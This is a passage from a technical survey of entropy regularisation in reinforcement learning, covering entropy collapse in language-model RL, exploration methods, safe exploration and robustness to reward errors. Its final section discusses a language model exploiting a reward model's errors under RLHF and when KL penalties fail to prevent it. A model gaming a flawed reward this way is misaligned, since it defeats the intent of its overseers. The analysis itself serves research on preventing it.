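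*What Broke & Why* (2026), a report on practical experience of such training, describes how a collapse can reinforce itself: rewarding successes narrows the model's output, so it finds fewer new successes and narrows further. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) gives one reason why learning then stops. The popular algorithm GRPO scores each answer against other answers to the same question. If they are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

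But entropy also falls when a learner gets better. As the machine's operator moves from p = 0.5 to p = 1, the entropy drops from 0.693 to 0 and nothing of value is lost. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) makes this point about language models, where a fall may mean fewer errors, less redundant wording or the loss of correct alternatives. In a small artificial test, *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) found that rewarding the right format changed the final entropy by 2.45 nats (units of entropy with natural logarithms) without changing how much the model explored. In some cases, though, correct alternatives do seem to be lost. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that training can make some correct solutions harder to reach even as first-attempt accuracy rises.

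### Whether an entropy bonus prevents the collapse

Cui and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, a plain entropy bonus. Weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, but 0.01 made the entropy explode. A weight of 0.005 kept it stable, but accuracy was no better than without the bonus. A KL penalty towards the original model also stabilised the entropy but made accuracy worse.

They had more success by restricting learning on the few tokens with the highest covariance. Their method Clip-Cov excludes a random selection of these tokens from learning, and KL-Cov penalises the policy for moving away from its previous version on them. KL-Cov raised average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks from 38.6% to 40.6% for a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 45.8% to 52.2% for one with 32 billion.

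*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods with an adaptive bonus on a different 7-billion-parameter model. The bonus's weight adjusts much like the temperature in soft actor-critic. It goes up by a fixed amount when the entropy is below a threshold and down when it is above, and the bonus applies only below the threshold. All the models were trained only on maths.

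| Method | Maths accuracy | Solved within 64 attempts, maths | Accuracy on other tasks | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 44.99% | 71.26% | 21.10% | 0.02 |
| With adaptive bonus, threshold 0.2 | 43.05% | 72.12% | 19.21% | 0.20 |
| With adaptive bonus, threshold 0.37 | 45.35% | 73.75% | 17.98% | 0.31 |
| With Clip-Cov | 44.96% | 75.83% | 19.45% | 0.21 |
| With KL-Cov | 43.54% | 74.43% | 19.21% | 0.20 |

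The methods that kept entropy up solved more of the maths problems at least once in 64 attempts, as expected if entropy preserves alternative solutions, but they hardly changed average accuracy in maths. Their lower average on other tasks comes from coding, where accuracy fell from 12.4% under plain GRPO to between 6.3% and 7.9%. Accuracy in following instructions stayed about the same or rose slightly. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov did not repeat the gains found by Cui and colleagues. Jin and colleagues also report that a model trained with the bonus was less overconfident in its wrong answers.

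Results elsewhere are just as mixed. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) finds that performance suffers both when entropy collapses and when it explodes. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that some researchers have improved performance by minimising entropy. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports better reasoning after adding an entropy term to the advantage. But when Jin and colleagues tested a method of this kind, accuracy in maths rose to 45.54% while entropy collapsed even further than under plain GRPO, so the gain did not come from a more random policy.

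Several papers from 2026 explain why a plain bonus suits robots better than language models. A language model chooses from a huge vocabulary in which most tokens are wrong at any given point, and a uniform bonus moves probability towards all of them. *TRE* (2026) points out that one wrong token can spoil all the reasoning that follows, so the chance of an error-free chain falls steeply as the chain gets longer. Similarly, an agent on the cliff path with a 0.67% chance of slipping at each step survives 100 steps about half the time but 1,000 steps only about 0.1% of the time. That agent can switch to the wide path, but a language model has no safer route if one slip can ruin any long argument. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) also finds that entropy bonuses behave well for short outputs but are fragile for outputs of thousands of tokens. According to *Compress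 the Easy, Explore the Hard* (2026), entropy regularisation also tends to make answers longer.

Newer methods therefore try to add entropy only where a choice matters. *PAEC* (2026), for example, penalises low entropy at the points in an argument where the model's decision matters most, but not at other tokens. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), an overview of the field, also favours controlling entropy token by token, but notes that researchers have trained strong models both with and without an explicit entropy bonus.

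## Where random action explores badly or unsafely

An entropy penalty gives every action a nonzero probability, but the softmax policy depends only on the agent's value estimates, not on how much data supports them. Suppose the machine's operator estimates that both speeds are worth 0.5. The policy then chooses "fast" half the time, whether that estimate comes from one trial or ten thousand. Researchers disagree about whether exploring this way finds what the agent does not yet know, and whether it is safe while the agent is learning.

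### A chain of twenty choices

In one example task, an agent chooses left or right 20 times and earns a reward only if it goes right every time. Until it sees the reward, it estimates that both actions are worth zero, so the softmax policy chooses each with probability 1/2 at any temperature. The agent therefore succeeds with probability 1/2²⁰, or about once in a million attempts.

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) tests learners on a version of the chain problem called DeepSea. The agent starts in the top left corner of a grid, and each move takes it down one row and one column left or right. The reward is in the bottom right corner, and each move to the right carries a small penalty, which makes the problem harder for an entropy-regularised agent. With a penalty of 0.01 and τ = 0.1, the agent goes right only 47.5%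 of the time and completes a chain of 20 about once in 2.9 million attempts.

An agent that keeps track of which moves it has tried can do far better. Over 20 rows it can reach 210 squares, with two moves from each, so if it tried a new move in every attempt, it would find the reward within 420 attempts.

In the experiments, two algorithms that track uncertainty learned in a manageable time on large grids, but soft Q-learning, which uses soft values as G-learning does, did not. The same happened when small neural networks replaced the tables of values.

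### One unknown action

O'Donoghue and colleagues criticise a framework that derives entropy regularisation from probability theory. In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) shows that the entropy-regularised problem is exactly equivalent to probabilistic inference when actions have deterministic outcomes, and approximately equivalent otherwise. The framework assumes that the probability of a course of action being optimal is proportional to exp(total expected reward/τ). Inferring the best action from these probabilities leads to the softmax policy.

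O'Donoghue and colleagues object that these probabilities do not suit an uncertain agent. The formula uses only expected rewards, so it does not account for the possibility that an action with a low expected reward has a good chance of being the best one.

Their example has N actions, and each episode, or run of the task, lasts one step. The first action gives a reward of 1. The second always gives +2 or always gives −2, with equal probability, and the agent does not know which. The rest give 0.999. Performance is measured by regret, the total reward lost compared with acting optimally from the start. The best plan is to try the second action immediately. Half the time it gives −2, which is 3 less than the first action, and the agent never repeats it, so the average regret is 1.5.

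Thompson sampling, one of the two uncertainty-tracking algorithms in the DeepSea test, does nearly as well. In each episode it samples a possible environment according to its current probability and acts optimally for that environment. Here it has an even chance in each episode of trying the unknown action, until it first does so, and its average regret is 2.

The unknown action has an expected reward of 0, while the other N − 1 actions are worth about 1. With ten actions and a temperature of τ = 0.5, an agent using soft Q-learning chooses the unknown action 1.5% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 reduces that to about once in 200,000 episodes. If the action does pay 2, the agent earns about 1 less than it could in each episode until it tries that action. Even at the best temperature, regret grows in proportion to N.

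### K-learning

The repair that O'Donoghue and colleagues propose is K-learning, the other uncertainty-tracking algorithm in the DeepSea test. It keeps the softmax policy but replaces the expected value of an action with

τ log E[exp(Q/τ)]

where the expectation is over what the agent believes the action's true value Q might be. If the agent knows Q exactly, the expression equals Q. If not, it is higher than the average of the possible values. For the action worth +2 or −2, it is 1.65 at τ = 0.5, compared with an average of 0. The effect on the probability of trying that action, with ten actions, is large:

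| Temperature τ | Soft Q-learning | K-learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 0.0005% | 99.9% |

Lowering the temperature makes soft Q-learning choose the unknown action less often and K-learning choose it more often. K-learning's average regret on this problem is at most 2.2.

When there are many states, computing the expression exactly is hard, so K-learning uses an upper bound that satisfies a soft Bellman equation:

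K(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + σ²/(2τ n(s, a)) + Σ P̂(s′|s, a) V(s′)

Here r̂ and P̂ are the agent's current estimates, V is the soft value computed from K, n(s, a) is the number of earlier visits to the pair and σ measures the initial uncertainty. The middle term follows from the expression above when the agent's uncertainty is normally distributed with variance σ²/n. With σ = 1 and τ = 0.5, this term adds 1 to the value of an action after one visit and 0.01 after a hundred. The same temperature sets both this bonus and the randomness of the policy, and K-learning changes it on a fixed schedule between episodes. Because the value V of a state includes the bonuses of later states, the agent will seek out distant states that it knows little about, as the chain of 20 choices requires.

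O'Donoghue (2021), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, proves that the expected regret is at most of order

L^(3/2) √(SAT)

apart from logarithmic factors. L is the length of an episode, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and T is the total number of steps. The expectation averages over the environments the agent considers possible. Four times as many steps only double the bound, so the average loss per step falls towards zero. The bound also grows only polynomially with L, whereas the time that coin-tossing needs on the chain doubles with every extra choice.

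O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that entropy-regularised algorithms can perform extremely well where exploration is not the bottleneck, so their criticism is compatible with many of soft actor-critic's successes. They leave open how to extend K-learning to large problems.

K-learning seeks out unknown actions even when they could be very harmful. For example, if an unknown action gives a reward of either +2 or −1,000 with equal probability, its expected reward is −499. Yet at τ = 0.5 the expression above still gives 1.65, because the exponential makes the bad outcome's contribution negligible. One trial is worthwhile if the agent has well over a thousand episodes left and can withstand the loss, but it is a poor choice if −1,000 represents a destroyed robot.

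### How an entropy bonus can steer an agent into failure

The cliff-walking agent in the previous section was cautious because precise control incurred an entropy penalty. The same penalty can drive an agent away from the only safe course if that course requires precision. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, study tasks in which only a narrow range of actions works at critical moments. Once the agent has left the good course, all its actions are about equally bad, so it can act randomly without losing more reward and collect the full entropy bonus.

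In the paper's smallest example, the agent first picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state and any other number leads to a bad one. In the good state the agent picks again, and earns 1 if the second number is between −0.1 and 0.1 but loses 20 otherwise. In the bad state it loses 1 whatever it does. The agent should therefore pick a negative number and then one near zero.

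At γ = 0.99 and τ = 1, with plain entropy, the soft values of the two first choices are

good state: 0.99 × log(0.2 e¹ + 1.8 e⁻²⁰) = −0.603

bad state: 0.99 × log(2 e⁻¹) = −0.304

The bad state scores higher because confining the second number to a tenth of the range in the good state lowers the entropy by log 10, or about 2.3, which outweighs the difference of 2 in reward. The risk of losing 20 has almost no effect, since the softmax policy misses the narrow range less than once in a hundred million tries. At any temperature below about 0.87, the good state would score higher.

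An exact softmax policy would choose the bad state 57% of the time. Soft actor-critic did worse because its Gaussian policy has a single peak, which settled in the middle of the wrong half. Zhang and colleagues also ran proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy gradient algorithm, without an entropy bonus, and it learned the right choice.

They generalise the example in a theorem by inserting a gate between a state and each of its successors. At each gate, one range of actions lets the agent continue and another ends the task. By adjusting the widths of these ranges and the final reward, they can make the entropy-regularised optimum follow any chosen policy, even the worst one, without changing the value of the unregularised optimum. However, because the gates belong to the successor states, they cannot change the ranking of two actions that lead to the same successors with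 the same probabilities.

The theorem is consistent with the earlier bound on the regularisation error, which is τ times the optimal policy's divergence from the reference. With continuous actions, that divergence grows without limit as the range of workable actions narrows. The theorem shows only that such traps can exist at a given temperature, so experiments are needed to measure how often they occur.

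### Six control tasks

Zhang and colleagues compared soft actor-critic with PPO on six simulated tasks, with five random seeds each. PPO did better at keeping a fast vehicle on a curved path, flying a four-rotor drone along a line and making a four-legged robot walk. Soft actor-critic did much better at balancing a two-link arm, getting round a wall and making the one-legged Hopper hop. In the wall task, PPO's policy became less random too early and got stuck in front of the wall, as expected under the second view.

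Soft actor-critic can fail when a task needs precise control. It learned to fly a quadrotor well with simplified dynamics, but always failed when it had to set the speeds of all four rotors separately.

The two algorithms differ in more than entropy, so a modified soft actor-critic is a better test. It trains a second critic whose action values leave out future entropy bonuses, and the policy update uses this critic in states where the two critics disagree strongly about the actions. The policy always keeps the entropy bonus for its current choice, so the modification changes only the influence of future bonuses, which misled the agent in the small example.

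| Method | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, τ = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| Soft actor-critic, automatic temperature | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| Soft actor-critic, modified | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |
| Soft Q-learning | −2,715 ± 453 | −6,083 ± 1,632 | 2,998 ± 158 |
| Soft Q-learning, modified | −2,078 ± 267 | −4,499 ± 864 | 3,116 ± 25 |

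The entries are average returns (higher is better) with standard deviations. Removing the misleading bonuses roughly halved the quadrotor's loss, which supports the explanation. For the vehicle under soft actor-critic, the improvement is about as large as the spread between runs, so this is weaker evidence. The automatic temperature helped with the vehicle but made the quadrotor worse. It applies one temperature to every state, but the agent needs precision in only some of them.

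Zhang and colleagues do not present the modified algorithm as a practical solution, because comparing the critics across all actions is unrealistic with many action dimensions. Their tasks also have no cost limit. A vehicle that leaves its path loses reward, but the experiment does not count accidents. It therefore shows that entropy can cause control failures, but not how unsafe the agent was while learning.

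### Rewarding coverage instead of noise

One reply to both criticisms is to reward state entropy instead, which an agent cannot raise just by acting randomly in one place. On the chain of 20 choices, for example, an agent that chooses by coin toss almost never reaches the far right column. A policy that stays at the left edge for a random time and then goes right at every step can reach all 21 final columns equally often, so it finds the reward about once in 21 attempts.

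As with a cost limit, no fixed reward on state-action pairs can produce such behaviour in general, because the best policy may have to be random. Zahavy and colleagues use a game in which the reward keeps changing. In each round, one player sets the reward according to how often the agent has visited each pair so far, and the agent learns the best policy for that reward. For entropy, the reward is −log of the pair's occupancy, apart from a constant. This gives 0.69 for a pair that takes up half the agent's time and 4.6 for one that takes up 1%. The average of the agent's policies over all rounds converges to the optimum.

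The state-entropy reward resembles K-learning's bonus in that both favour rarely visited state-action pairs. K-learning's bonus for a pair fades as the agent learns about it, but the state-entropy reward keeps encouraging the agent to visit all states equally often, including those it already knows perfectly. Visiting states evenly does not make exploration safe, because the agent also visits the dangerous ones.

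### Exploring under a cost limit

Yang and Spaan (2023), in *CEM*, add a cost limit to the state-entropy objective. Their agent has no task reward and maximises the entropy of the states it visits over a fixed number of steps, while keeping its expected total cost below the limit. The algorithm estimates the entropy from the distance between each visited state and its nearest neighbours, which avoids modelling the whole distribution. It raises the weight on cost while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it while the average is below.

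The constrained state-entropy algorithm was tested on five tasks, from steering a point around a hazard to driving a simulated car among moving obstacles, with ten runs each. One comparison algorithm maximised state entropy without a safety limit. It explored the most, but that included the unsafe areas. Another, a version of soft actor-critic, maximised policy entropy under the same limit. Its final policies were safe, but it explored poorly in three of the five tasks. Random actions tend to cancel out, so an agent that tosses a coin to choose the direction of each of 100 unit steps along a line typically ends up only about 10 units from where it began. Only the constrained state-entropy algorithm both explored well and met the limit by the end of training.

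The comparison favours state entropy over policy entropy as an objective for exploring within limits, though the algorithms also differed in how they learned. Even if training converges to a safe policy, the early policies are not guaranteed to be safe, because the weight on cost rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit.

A trained explorer can still make later learning safer. Yang and Spaan used the explorers to guide new agents learning a task. Agents guided by the explorer trained without a limit soon earned high rewards but were no safer than agents that learned from scratch. Those guided by the policy-entropy explorer stayed safe but earned less than agents without a guide. Those guided by the constrained state-entropy explorer learned quickly and stayed safe during training. The danger then lies in training the explorer, which could be done in a simulator.

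Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, describe earlier methods of this kind as heuristic and offer a guarantee. Their policy gradient penalty method maximises the joint entropy of state-action pairs minus a weight w times the square of any excess over the limit. For the machine with its cost limit of 0.4, ignoring reward, the objective is

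H(p) − w · max(0, p − 0.4)²

Maximising entropy alone would give p = 0.5. With w = 10 the optimum is 0.417, and with w = 100 it is 0.402. The penalty brings the cost close to the limit, but the cost always stays above it.

The guarantee has the same form. For any tolerance ε, the method can find a policy whose expected entropy is within ε of the best permitted value and whose expected excess over the limit is at most ε. This guarantee applies to the last policy the method produces, whereas some earlier ones covered only the average over all the policies tried, which can hide violations. If the machine's operator spent half of training at p = 0.2 and half at p = 0.6, the average cost would be exactly 0.4 even though half the policies broke the limit.

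The theory covers finite problems in which some policy meets the constraint. On a grid world, Wolf and colleagues found the method robust to noisy gradients and to the choice of penalty weight. On two continuous-control tasks outside the theory, the policies stayed within the constraint late in training. Both the theorem and these tests concern safe convergence.

### Staying safe during learning

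Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2026), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problems with Entropy Regularization*, aim to make exploration itself safe. Without knowing the transition probabilities, their agent must reach a goal at the lowest cost while keeping the probability of entering an unsafe state before then below a limit, such as 5%. The algorithm is meant to keep the risk below this limit throughout learning, with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes. The agent may still enter unsafe states. At a risk of 5% per episode, it would do so in about 50 of 1,000 episodes.

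Their first algorithm has no entropy term. Before each episode it solves a linear programme over occupancy measures, using the most favourable transition probabilities that fit the data. It lowers the estimated costs of poorly known actions to encourage the agent to try them, but is cautious about safety, adding a margin to the estimated danger of every action. The margin shrinks slowly as data accumulates. In a problem with 10 states and 2 actions, run for 1,000 episodes at 90% confidence, suppose an action has led to an unsafe state 2% of the time and otherwise to one safe state. With the margin included, its estimated danger is still above 100% after 1,000 tries and is 5.7% after 100,000.

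With margins this wide, the agent needs something safe to do while it gathers data, and the assumptions provide it:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite, and the agent can reach the goal from every other state under any deterministic policy.
- Every episode ends within a known maximum number of steps.
- In each state from which danger is one step away, there is a safe action whose chance of leading to an unsafe state is at most the risk limit divided by that maximum.

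If the limit is 5% and an episode lasts at most 100 steps, the safe action must lead to an unsafe state no more than once in 2,000 times. If the designer cannot say which states are close to danger, every state needs such an action. Mazumdar and colleagues derive the maximum episode length from the fact that every episode eventually ends, but that fact does not guarantee a maximum. An episode that ends with probability 0.5 at each step can last for any number of steps.

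The second algorithm adds an entropy term to the first. Mazumdar and colleagues report that this lowers regret, in their bounds and in their experiments, and makes it vary much less from episode to episode. The smaller variation is to be expected, because a strongly convex penalty limits how far the policy can move when an estimate changes slightly.

The two algorithms are meant to differ only in the entropy term, so comparing them isolates its effect on regret and stability. It doesn't isolate the effect on safety, because both algorithms have the safety margins and the safe actions. To separate the effects of entropy and this safety mechanism, an experimenter could run four versions of one learner in a simulator: with neither, with each alone, and with both. All four should receive the same amount of experience, and the experimenter should measure regret and count visits to unsafe states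 during learning. If entropy makes exploration safer by itself, it should reduce those visits even when the mechanism is off.

The experimenter should repeat the test at several temperatures, since one failure could be due to a badly chosen temperature. Repeating it with the Tsallis penalty would show whether any benefit is specific to Shannon entropy or comes from the smoother policy changes that any strongly convex penalty provides.

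## Entropy as protection against errors in the reward

In the last two sections, agents could misjudge an action, but they were pursuing the right reward. A designer can also write down the wrong reward, or learn an inaccurate one from too few human judgements. On the third view of entropy, a penalised policy hedges against such errors because it does not rely entirely on the action that the stated reward favours. The policy's penalised return exactly equals its ordinary return after an imagined adversary has changed the reward to do as much harm as a certain limit allows.

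### The game against an adversary

The derivation uses convex duality. A convex function is the highest of all the linear functions that never rise above it. For a penalty Ω on the action probabilities in a single state, this means

Ω(π) = max over Δ of [ Σ π(a) Δ(a) − Ω\*(Δ) ]

where Ω\* is the convex conjugate of Ω. Subtracting the penalty from the expected reward turns the maximum into a minimum:

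Σ π(a) r(a) − Ω(π) = min over Δ of [ Σ π(a) (r(a) − Δ(a)) + Ω\*(Δ) ]

The right side describes an adversary who lowers the reward of each action by Δ(a), or raises it if Δ(a) is negative, and pays a charge Ω\*(Δ) for doing so. For τ times the KL divergence, the charge is τ[Σ π₀(a) exp(Δ(a)/τ) − 1]. It is zero at the adversary's best choice, so a limit can replace it:

Σ π₀(a) exp(Δ(a)/τ) ≤ 1

The rewards r − Δ that satisfy this limit form the robust set. Within it the adversary does most harm by choosing

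Δ(a) = τ log[π(a)/π₀(a)]

which lowers the reward of the actions that the policy favours more than the reference does, and raises the others.

For the machine without its cost limit, with τ = 0.5 and a uniform reference, the operator's softmax policy runs it fast with probability 0.881. The adversary's best reply is:

| Action | Probability | Stated reward | Change | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
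| Fast | 0.881 | 1 | −0.283 | 0.717 |
| Slow | 0.119 | 0 | +0.717 | 0.717 |

Both speeds now earn 0.717, the soft value of the problem, so the operator cannot gain by changing policy. If the operator always ran the machine fast, the adversary would instead lower the reward for "fast" by 0.347, leaving a return of 0.653. Compared with always running fast, the softmax policy earns 0.12 less if the stated reward is right and 0.06 more in the worst case.

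With several states, the action value Q takes the place of the reward, and the worst change to each action's reward is its soft advantage, Q − V. Brekelmans and colleagues computed these changes on a grid where the agent earned 5 for reaching a goal and lost 1 for stepping into water. Next to the goal, the adversary lowered the reward for moving onto it and raised the rewards for moving towards the water. They also extended the duality to Tsallis entropy and related penalties. With these penalties, the agent may not be indifferent between all actions after the adversary's changes, because an action with zero probability may still be worth less than the others.

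### Which errors the guarantee covers

The limit excludes some ordinary mistakes. Suppose "fast" is really worth 0.9 instead of the stated 1, while "slow" is worth 0 as stated. This reward is outside the robust set because the adversary may lower "fast" by 0.1 only if it raises "slow" by at least 0.125. The adversary can never lower "fast" by more than τ log 2, or 0.347, however much it raises "slow".

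The same formula still gives a weaker guarantee for errors outside the set. The return is at least the penalised return minus

τ log Σ π₀(a) exp(Δ(a)/τ)

If the designer has swapped the two rewards by mistake, this comes to 0.66 and the guaranteed return is only 0.05. The softmax policy would actually earn 0.12, while always running fast would earn nothing and tossing a coin would earn 0.5. At this temperature, the penalty protects well against small errors but hardly at all against swapped rewards.

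With several states, the robust set can also depend on the policy. Brekelmans and colleagues impose the limit in each state separately, and with the KL penalty this gives the same set for every policy. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, impose it only on average over the states the policy visits. The adversary can then greatly reduce the reward in a state the agent seldom enters and offset this with small increases elsewhere.

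For example, suppose an error lowers every reward in state B by 0.9 and raises every reward in state A by 0.1. For a policy that spends 10% of its time in B, the average change is zero, so the altered reward is in that policy's set. A policy that spends half its time in B loses 0.4, and the altered reward is outside its set.

This weakens the guarantee, because each policy is safe only against its own list of errors. A designer worried about a particular error can check whether it is on the list only after training the policy, and retraining may remove it. A smaller list, with a limit in every state, avoids this problem. Every policy's list contains it, and the penalised optimum has the best worst-case return against the errors on it.

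### Whether a stronger penalty protects more

Eysenbach and Levine come to the surprising conclusion that raising the temperature makes the robust set smaller. They analyse plain entropy, for which the limit has no reference policy:

Σ exp(Δ(a)/τ) ≤ 1

No Δ(a) can then be positive, so the "adversary" can only raise rewards. In the machine's worst case at τ = 0.5, both speeds earn 1.063. The stated reward itself is outside the set, and Eysenbach and Levine write that the method is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on. Raising both rewards by 0.5 would satisfy the limit at τ = 0.5 but not at τ = 1, where the smallest equal increase that satisfies it is 0.693.

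Brekelmans and colleagues reply that this happens only because the reference was left out. With a uniform reference, the set of rewards the adversary can choose from always includes the stated reward and grows with the temperature τ. The adversary cannot lower the reward for "fast" by 0.4 at τ = 0.5, but it can at τ = 1 if it also raises the reward for "slow" by at least 0.68.

Both calculations are correct and describe the same policy. Their results differ because the guaranteed returns differ. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1 increases the guaranteed return from 1.063 to 1.313 under plain entropy, but lowers it from 0.717 to 0.620 with a uniform reference. No policy can earn 1.313 unless the true rewards are higher than the stated ones, which is why fewer rewards qualify. The version with a reference is more useful for a designer who wants to know what happens if rewards are lower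 than expected. In that version, a stronger penalty protects against more errors, but the guaranteed return is lower.

### Tests with altered and unknown rewards

Eysenbach and Levine tested the result on four simulated control tasks. They compared an entropy-regularised agent with a standard agent and an agent trained against an adversarial reward at each update. They then scored all the agents on the worst-case reward from the theorem, and only the entropy-regularised agent did well.

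This is weaker evidence than it seems. At τ = 1, the worst-case reward is r(s, a) − log π(a|s), which averages to the reward plus the entropy bonus, so the test scored the agents on an objective that only one of them had been trained to maximise. The test confirms that the algorithm works as intended, but not that designers' actual errors resemble the adversary's.

Assuming an adversary is also a pessimistic way to model errors in the reward. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, consider a milder case, in which the agent does not know which of several goals is correct and keeps trying until it succeeds. For example, a cookie is in one of two jars, and the agent believes with probability 0.8 that it is in the left one. If the agent always looks there, it will never find the cookie if it is in the other jar. Looking left with probability x on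 each try takes 0.8/x + 0.2/(1 − x) tries on average, which is lowest when the probabilities of looking in each jar are proportional to the square roots of the beliefs. That gives x = 2/3 and an average of 1.8 tries, compared with 2 for choosing by coin toss.

An entropy-regularised agent at τ = 1 behaves this way if its reward for each jar is half the logarithm of the belief. But the result depends on the agent not remembering its failures. An agent that remembers them would look left and then right, and need only 1.2 tries on average.

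### Changed transitions

Designers also get the transitions wrong, for instance when they train a robot in a simulator with the wrong friction. Eysenbach and Levine extend their theorem to this case, but only as a lower bound and only for a different training reward. For an episode of T steps, the agent has to maximise entropy together with

(1/T) log r(s, a) + entropy of the next state given s and a

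The rewards must be positive, and computing the second term requires a model of the transitions unless their randomness is the same everywhere. The size of the permitted disturbance is at least the policy's total entropy over the episode, so a higher temperature permits larger disturbances. However, the set of permitted disturbances excludes some plausible ones. In the paper's example with normally distributed noise, the adversary can shift the next state only if it also increases the noise. A shift that leaves the noise unchanged, as a miscalibrated motor might produce, counts as infinitely large.

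Eysenbach and Levine's experiments are more encouraging than their theorem. In one, a robot arm learned to push a puck to a goal, and they then put an obstacle in the way. The standard agent had learned one route and almost always hit the obstacle, whereas the entropy-regularised agent used many routes and often got round it. In another, the robot had to put a peg in a hole, and a search algorithm looked for the most damaging place to move the hole. Both agents coped with small moves, only the entropy-regularised one coped with moves of 1.5 or 2 cm, and neither coped with larger ones. When the masses of simulated robots changed, a large entropy weight did at least as well as two methods designed for robustness, but small weights were not enough. Eysenbach and Levine also knocked the puck aside mid-episode, and only the agent with the largest entropy weight coped with the bigger knocks.

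Adding the same amount of noise everywhere is a poor substitute for entropy regularisation. In a navigation task with penalised areas near the start, an agent with standard training plus independent noise could find a way round a new obstacle, but it also strayed into those areas. The entropy-regularised agent moved precisely near them and more randomly later on.

Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a nonzero penalty that depends only on the policy and the stated transitions cannot be exactly equivalent to robustness against altered transitions, although such an equivalence holds for altered rewards. Suppose that, for every reward, the penalised return equals the worst return over some set of altered transitions. Now let every action in every state earn the same reward c. The return is then c under any transitions,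 including the worst, so the penalty must be zero. Since the penalty does not depend on the reward, it must be zero for all rewards. The equivalence therefore fails for policy entropy, state entropy and any mixture of the two. Lower bounds are still possible, and Ashlag and colleagues prove one for state entropy.

The theorem may not apply to a penalty that depends on the agent's values. *Twice Regularized MDPs* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) uses one that grows with the size of the value function. To see why, suppose an adversary can move 5% of the probability from the best next state to the worst. If these states are worth 10 and 0, the agent loses 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 at γ = 0.9, but if both are worth 10 it loses nothing. An entropy penalty is the same in both cases, while a value-dependent penalty can differ between them. However, the value-dependent penalty changes with the agent's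 value estimates, so errors in those estimates also affect the protection.

### Policy entropy and state entropy under disturbance

Ashlag and colleagues extend the adversary duality to state entropy. The adversary lowers the rewards of the states that a state-entropy agent visits most, whereas against a policy-entropy agent it lowers the rewards of the actions the agent prefers in each state. At a very low temperature, no state's average reward can fall by more than the adversary's budget. At a very high temperature, the budget limits only the average fall over all states, so with 100 states and a budget of 0.1 the adversary could lower a single state's average reward by 10. State entropy should therefore help most when a large error in the reward is concentrated in one place.

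They tested this prediction in MiniGrid, where an agent crosses an empty grid to a goal in the opposite corner. They trained agents with no penalty, with policy entropy and with state entropy, choosing for each penalty the largest weight that cost less than 5% of performance on the original task. They then changed the grid and ran each policy for 200 episodes, with 25 random seeds per method:

| Change after training | Result |
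|---|---|
| One large wall | State entropy clearly ahead of both other methods |
| Seven scattered blocks | Both penalties better than none, policy entropy slightly ahead |
| Goal moved to a random square | Policy entropy better than no penalty, state entropy better still |

The second experiment, Pusher, was a puck-pushing task like the one Eysenbach and Levine used, again with 25 seeds and 200 episodes. When blocks were placed across the direct route, the state-entropy agent succeeded substantially more often than the policy-entropy agent. Ashlag and colleagues explain that policy entropy tends to vary the agent's moves around one main route, which a large obstacle can block, while state entropy spreads the agent over several routes. With the obstacle in place, performance improved as the weight on state entropy increased, then levelled off.

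The state-entropy agents also had some policy entropy, without which training was unstable, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of state entropy. To separate the two, Ashlag and colleagues took a trained policy, removed its policy-entropy term and continued training for two million steps. Its policy entropy fell sharply, but it coped with the obstacle about as well as before, which suggests that state entropy accounted for most of the robustness. The experimenters also measured state entropy over the puck's position, which was the feature the obstacle affected. A designer who does not know what will go wrong may choose a less helpful feature.

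State entropy is also harder to estimate than policy entropy. With D state features, halving the estimation error takes about 2^D times as many trial runs, or roughly a thousand times as many for ten features, whereas policy entropy needs only four times as many. An algorithm that estimates state entropy from a single run can reward the agent for following the same long, winding path every time. In Pusher, using few runs per estimate removed much of state entropy's advantage over policy entropy and could reverse it. Performance without the obstacle hardly changed, so a designer who tested only the original task would not notice the problem.

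### KL penalties in language-model fine-tuning

Errors in the reward are hard to avoid when the reward comes from people's opinions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers from a language model, and a reward model is trained to predict their preferences. The language model is then trained to increase the predicted reward, usually with a KL penalty that keeps it close to its original version. The penalty is meant to prevent the language model from exploiting the reward model's errors, assuming the reward model is accurate for the kind of answers it was trained on.

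The adversary's limit shows when this protection can fail. Suppose a whole answer is one action, and X is the amount by which the reward model overrates it. The guarantee requires the average of exp(X/τ) over the original model's answers to be finite, where τ is the temperature. This average is finite at some temperature if extreme errors are rare enough, but if the errors are heavy-tailed, it is infinite at every temperature, so no KL penalty, however strong, gives any guarantee.

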